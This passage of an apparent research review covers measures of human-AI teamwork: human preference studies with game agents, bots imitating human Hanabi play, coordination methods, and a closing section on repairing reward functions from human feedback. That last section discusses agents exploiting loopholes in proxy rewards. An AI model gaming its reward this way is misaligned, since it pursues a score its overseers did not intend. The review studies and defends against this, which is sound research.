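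An AI-only measure gives each agent a single value, so it cannot match the opinions of both novices and experienced players when they disagree, as they did about Other-Play in 2021. At best, it predicts the participants' average opinion.

### Unequal contributions

People may also dislike a partner that leaves them too little to do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 287 people in a game where a person and an agent collect moving targets worth different points. They share a team score, but the screen also shows what each has earned. Every participant played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. After each pair of rounds, they chose the agent they preferred.

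All five agents plan up to three targets ahead with the same search program. The table shows how they differ and how often people chose each one over its rival.

| Agent | Rule | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes the best targets, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Like Ignorant, but leaves targets the person is heading for | 65% | 62% |
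| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but takes the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent and almost as high with Omit. With many targets, Omit scored slightly higher, though the difference could be chance. So people turned down one of the two highest-scoring agents about four times in five, when an agent they liked could have given them almost the same score. One participant praised an agent because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target".

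Mayer and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from what had happened in the two rounds. People tended to reject the agent with the larger gap between its score and theirs, though they minded the gap less when they were ahead. When there were few targets, they also tended to reject the agent that more often took targets they had already started towards. The scores themselves had no clear effect.

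The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that performance did not drive people's preferences. The Bayes factors for the human and AI scores, which compare how well the data fit with and without an effect, are between 0.8 and 1.4. A value near 1 means that the data fit about equally well either way. The Ignorant agent also stole the most targets and left people with their lowest scores, so part of the pattern may come from dislike of this one agent.

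The score gap would be hard to turn into an AI-only measure. Two copies of the same agent earn the same average score, so in self-play the average gap is zero for every agent, including Ignorant. The gap appears only when a fast planner plays with a slower human. A developer can count steals between AI agents, but would still need to test with people to learn how much each steal reduces their goodwill.

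Rewarding a small gap could also backfire. Mayer and colleagues made the Delay agent pause to reduce its advantage over people, but among those who compared it with Omit, 77% preferred Omit when there were few targets and 65% did when there were many. Only about 29 people judged each pair, so the 65% could easily be due to chance. Still, people seem to want room to contribute, which doesn't mean they want a partner that holds back until they catch up.

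### What the ratings capture

Predicting human ratings is useful only to the extent that the ratings capture what the developer cares about. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires to separate things that a single teamwork rating combines. The first has 14 statements about how cooperative the partner seems, such as whether it made its goals clear. The second has nine statements in three groups, which cover the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the participant's own.

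In one of their studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Questionnaire | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cooperative the partner seems | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
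| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People's view of their own contribution hardly changed, even with a partner they thought little of. The results of Mayer and colleagues seem to conflict with this because the two studies measured different things. In the target game, contribution meant points on a screen. The Hanabi statements are about effort and support, and a person can try hard with a partner that wastes every hint. Attig and colleagues also suspect that people like to think well of themselves. In Hanabi, answers to the statements about one's own contribution were not very consistent with one another, so this part of the questionnaire is a weak measure there.

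The other parts overlap heavily. In Hanabi, how cooperative a partner seemed correlated with how competent it seemed at 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the partner, and with how much the pair felt like a team at 0.76 to 0.83. The six statements behind the 2025 teamwork rating are about similar qualities, so that rating probably reflects one broad impression of the partner too. A measure that predicts it may be predicting which agents look competent. Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether their scores correlate with better task results, which they list as future work.

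Some of the small difference between the person and the rule-based agent may come from participants knowing which kind of partner they had. They did not know while they played, but the researchers told them before they filled in the questionnaires. A record of moves would not capture the effect of that knowledge.

### Bots trained on human games

A bot trained on human play lets a developer test an agent with a partner that is closer to a person than other AI agents are, at almost no cost per game. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs in two stages.

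1. A network learned to predict the next move in records of human games, given everything the player had seen so far. The result is a copy of human play.
2. The copy then practised in self-play to improve its score, with a penalty for drifting away from the original copy.

The second stage minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{bot}})$$

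where $L_{\text{score}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty for drifting, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The copies needed the second stage because imitation breaks down in positions that people rarely reach. In self-play, the two copies for two-player games lost all three bombs in 11% and 18% of games. After the second stage, the bots lost all three in at most 0.1% of games and averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points.

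Three checks suggest that the bots still play like people. They cooperate well with the original copies, except in games where the copies collapse. In games they had not seen, their first choice matches the human move in 63% of positions, and their top four choices include it in 95%. They also resemble people in how often they give hints and how much they know about the cards they play. When a hint token was available, people gave a hint on 47% of turns, and the bots on 45% and 48%. When people played a card, they knew on average 44% of its two attributes, colour and number, compared with 43% and 44% for the bots.

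Dizdarević and colleagues host the bots on their own server. Developers register a test in advance and get only 1,000 games, which makes it hard to train an agent to exploit the bots. Results with such bots have already shown that agents with high cross-play scores can still play poorly with partners that follow human conventions.

But the bots represent a narrow group of people, because all the records come from players who use H-Group's conventions. These players play very differently from a beginner who has just watched an explanation of the rules. In the 1,858 two-player games the researchers released, teams averaged 23.37 points and none scored below 13.

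The bots are also least reliable when their partner behaves strangely. If an agent makes a move that no person in the records made, the bot has no human reply to imitate. It can still respond to the move because it takes the history of the game into account, but the response comes from self-play and from what the network infers from less similar positions. An agent with odd conventions will make many such moves, and a developer most needs a realistic partner for that kind of agent.

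A bot cannot report that it has lost trust or carry a grudge into the next game. All three checks compare the bots with people who were playing with other people. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the bots and compare the experience with playing with other people.

### Agents that people like, trained without human data

Despite these gaps, methods that use no human data can produce agents that people like. CoMeDi did so in Overcooked, and influence-based team steering did too, though less conclusively. The clearest case is *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). It uses a version of a burrito-making game in which each player sees only the part of the kitchen around them, so their partner is often out of view.

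The PIP agent trains with partners generated by a network that has learned to imitate a varied population of AI agents. A second network estimates where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. During training, the program checks these estimates against the partner's true position and actions. After training, the agent has only its own observations.

Sixty-six people each played one two-minute game with PIP and one with each of two other agents, GAMMA and GOAT, without knowing which was which. The last row of the table gives the agents' scores in the most open of four kitchens, playing with 12 AI partners that none of them had trained with.

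| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 476.0 | 370.4 | 355.7 |
| Ranked first by | 72.7% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| Overall rating (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |
| Average score with AI partners | 249.0 | 165.5 | 163.3 |

PIP also scored highest with AI partners in the other three kitchens. A developer choosing by that AI-only score would have picked the agent people scored highest with and liked best.

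In Hanabi, by contrast, the correlation between people's scores with an agent and their ratings of it was only 0.203 without RandomBot, and the agent's score with agents from other methods did not predict those ratings. One difference is the size of the gaps in score. PIP scored 28% more with people than its nearest rival, a lead large enough for players to notice. GOAT and GAMMA were only 4% apart, which is less than the standard error of either average. People scored slightly more with GOAT but rated GAMMA higher in all six survey categories. Yang and colleagues report no statistical test between the two, so this reversal may be due to chance. It would also be consistent with people's opinions reflecting large leads in score but not small ones.

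That rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the Hanabi agents' scores with other methods ranged widely, from 6.2 to 16.4, and people still disliked the top two. The choice of AI partners probably matters as much. Yang and colleagues tested with partners trained to favour or avoid particular jobs, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients. A person might well have such habits, and chopped ingredients are useful to any partner. Many Hanabi agents differ instead in their private codes, so their hints are useful only to a partner who reads them as intended.

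The studies also collected opinions differently. All 66 people ranked the same three agents, so it did not matter if some judged more generously than others. In Hanabi, each person rated two of the eight agents, and disagreement between raters lowered the correlation. The contrast between 72.7% and 0.203 looks starker than it is, because a share of first choices and a correlation across individual ratings are on different scales.

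The burrito study compared only three agents, too few to establish why people liked the winner. Participants also found PIP much more predictable than the others, rating it 4.83, compared with 3.33 for GAMMA and 3.11 for GOAT. They may have liked PIP because it anticipated them, and the extra points may have been a by-product. One two-minute game also gives people little time to gain or lose trust in a partner.

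Another approach varies the task instead of the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by ordinary self-play, but each time in a new kitchen from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. A convention such as "I go up and you go down" works in a single fixed layout but fails when the counters move, so training favours habits that make sense in any kitchen.

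The idea was first tested in a small game where two players must reach different green squares. Agents trained with the squares in random places scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955. In Overcooked, people then scored higher with the cross-environment agent than with agents trained on populations of partners, and gave it better subjective ratings than every other method tested. Here too, the agent people rated highest may not have been the one they scored highest with, since its lead in score was over only one group of methods.

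GOAT applies a similar idea to partners, as a kind of automatic curriculum. A second network searches for practice partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with the current agent, so the agent keeps training on its weak points. GAMMA draws its partners at random from the same kind of generator. In the burrito study, the curriculum brought no clear benefit with people. But Yang and colleagues had retrained both methods for players with a limited view, so their result is weak evidence of how GOAT would do when the whole kitchen is visible.

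### Testing a measure before relying on it

To find out whether people care about a measure itself, a developer needs agents that differ in that measure and as little else as possible. Mayer and colleagues came close to this design, because three of their agents are Omit with one rule changed. Their regression suggests that people dislike a large score gap, but comparing Omit with Delay tests one way of reducing that gap, and people did not like it.

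The action entropy experiment suggested earlier would follow the same design. Its simplest version needs no training. A programmer would take one Hanabi agent and have it discard from one, three or five positions, without changing its hints.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose the true correlation between a measure and the agents' average ratings is $r$, and differences between agents make up a share $s$ of all variation in ratings. With $k$ ratings per agent, noise in the averages reduces the correlation that researchers can expect to see to

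$$r_{\text{seen}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/k}}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold, they need roughly

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}\, r_{\text{seen}}}\right)^2$$

agents. Take $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.16$, the illustrative share used earlier, and keep the total at the 482 ratings of the 2025 study. The best use of those ratings would then be about 44 agents with 11 ratings each, whereas the study had eight agents with about 60 ratings each. Even a true correlation of 0.75 would call for about 14 agents. These should come from many different methods, since 44 versions of OBL would repeat the problem of one family dominating the result.

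A measure should also predict people's opinions of agents that weren't used to choose it. Mayer and colleagues tested their regression on choices they had held back, and it predicted 62% of them correctly, against 50% for chance. A model that used people's questionnaire answers instead was right more than 80% of the time. But the held-back choices involved the same five agents. A harder test would leave out one agent, or in Hanabi a whole family such as OBL, fit the regression to the rest, and check how well it predicts people's opinions of the agents left out.

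The task should also vary. In the target game, raising the limit from five targets to 15 cut the share of people choosing Bottom-Feeder from 67% to 44%. When there are many good targets, an agent that collects the worst ones no longer looks considerate. A measure that rewarded leaving valuable targets to the person would have matched most people's choice at a limit of five, but not at 15.

Passing these tests shows only that a measure can be used to predict people's opinions of agents that were not trained on it. The remaining test is to train agents with the measure in their reward, at several different weights, and compare them with a control agent trained on the task score alone. People would play with each agent at intervals during training, without knowing which one they had. They would play several sessions, so that their trust had time to change. If the measure keeps rising while people's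 ratings level off or fall, the developer should stop training or change the reward.

### Repairing the reward from feedback

If human sessions show that a reward is going wrong, the developer can use people's answers to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It treats the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown correction $g$, and repeats four steps:

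1. Train an agent on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Collect complete runs of the task from this agent and from a reference policy, such as an older agent or a set of simple rules.
3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, add it to the proxy, and start again.

If the agent has found a loophole in the proxy, comparing its runs with the reference policy's runs will reveal it, because the agent's runs will look worse even though the proxy scores them higher.

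The fourth step has more than one solution. Suppose the proxy gives 30 points to a Hanabi game in which the agent scattered its discards and 26 to a game by the reference policy, and a person prefers the second. Under the model of choice that the method uses, the probability of that answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(26-30)}} \approx 0.02$$

so the reward needs correcting. Taking six points from the first game would raise the probability to about 0.88, and so would adding six to the second. The method favours taking points away, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous to some behaviour. It does this by penalising corrections to the preferred run. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, so that the repair leaves the sound parts of the reward alone. Both penalties fade over time, in case these assumptions are wrong.

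Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first applies if the true value of a run is a weighted sum of known features. The agents' total shortfall from the best policy then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds would cut the average shortfall per round about tenfold. The experiments used a simpler version of the method than the one this guarantee covers. The simpler version always compares the current agent with the reference policy, while the other sometimes compares different pairs of policies, chosen where uncertainty is greatest. That calculation is unmanageable in large tasks.

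For the simpler version, the researchers prove that once another round of repair leaves the agent's policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. They assume that people never make mistakes, judge each run by how far it fell short of the best possible play, and compare every pair of runs the two policies could produce.

The experiments used four tasks from the previous section: traffic, pandemic rules, insulin and the tomato garden. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences, with some random errors. After two corrections, the repaired reward produced better agents than every rival method in three of the tasks, and in traffic it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every rival in all four tasks, including the method that penalizes leaving familiar situations. The agents also outperformed the reference policy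 in all four tasks, and the method still worked when the reference policy was a random, untrained network. Each average comes from only three training runs.

In the insulin task, the agent eventually got worse when it was trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. A repaired reward is still a proxy, corrected only for behaviour that people have compared.

For Hanabi, the proxy could be the game score plus a few AI-only measures, with OBL level 1 as the reference policy. People would have to play the games instead of watching them, which makes each comparison slow. The correction applies to single steps, so it could learn that a certain discard annoys people. It could not learn that the same discard is forgivable in the tenth game but ruinous in the first, unless the program keeps a record of the earlier games. The proofs also assume that the task behaves the same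 way in every round, which may not hold when returning participants have already formed a view of the agent. A developer could bring in new people for each round and never see how trust develops, or keep the same people and lose the guarantee.
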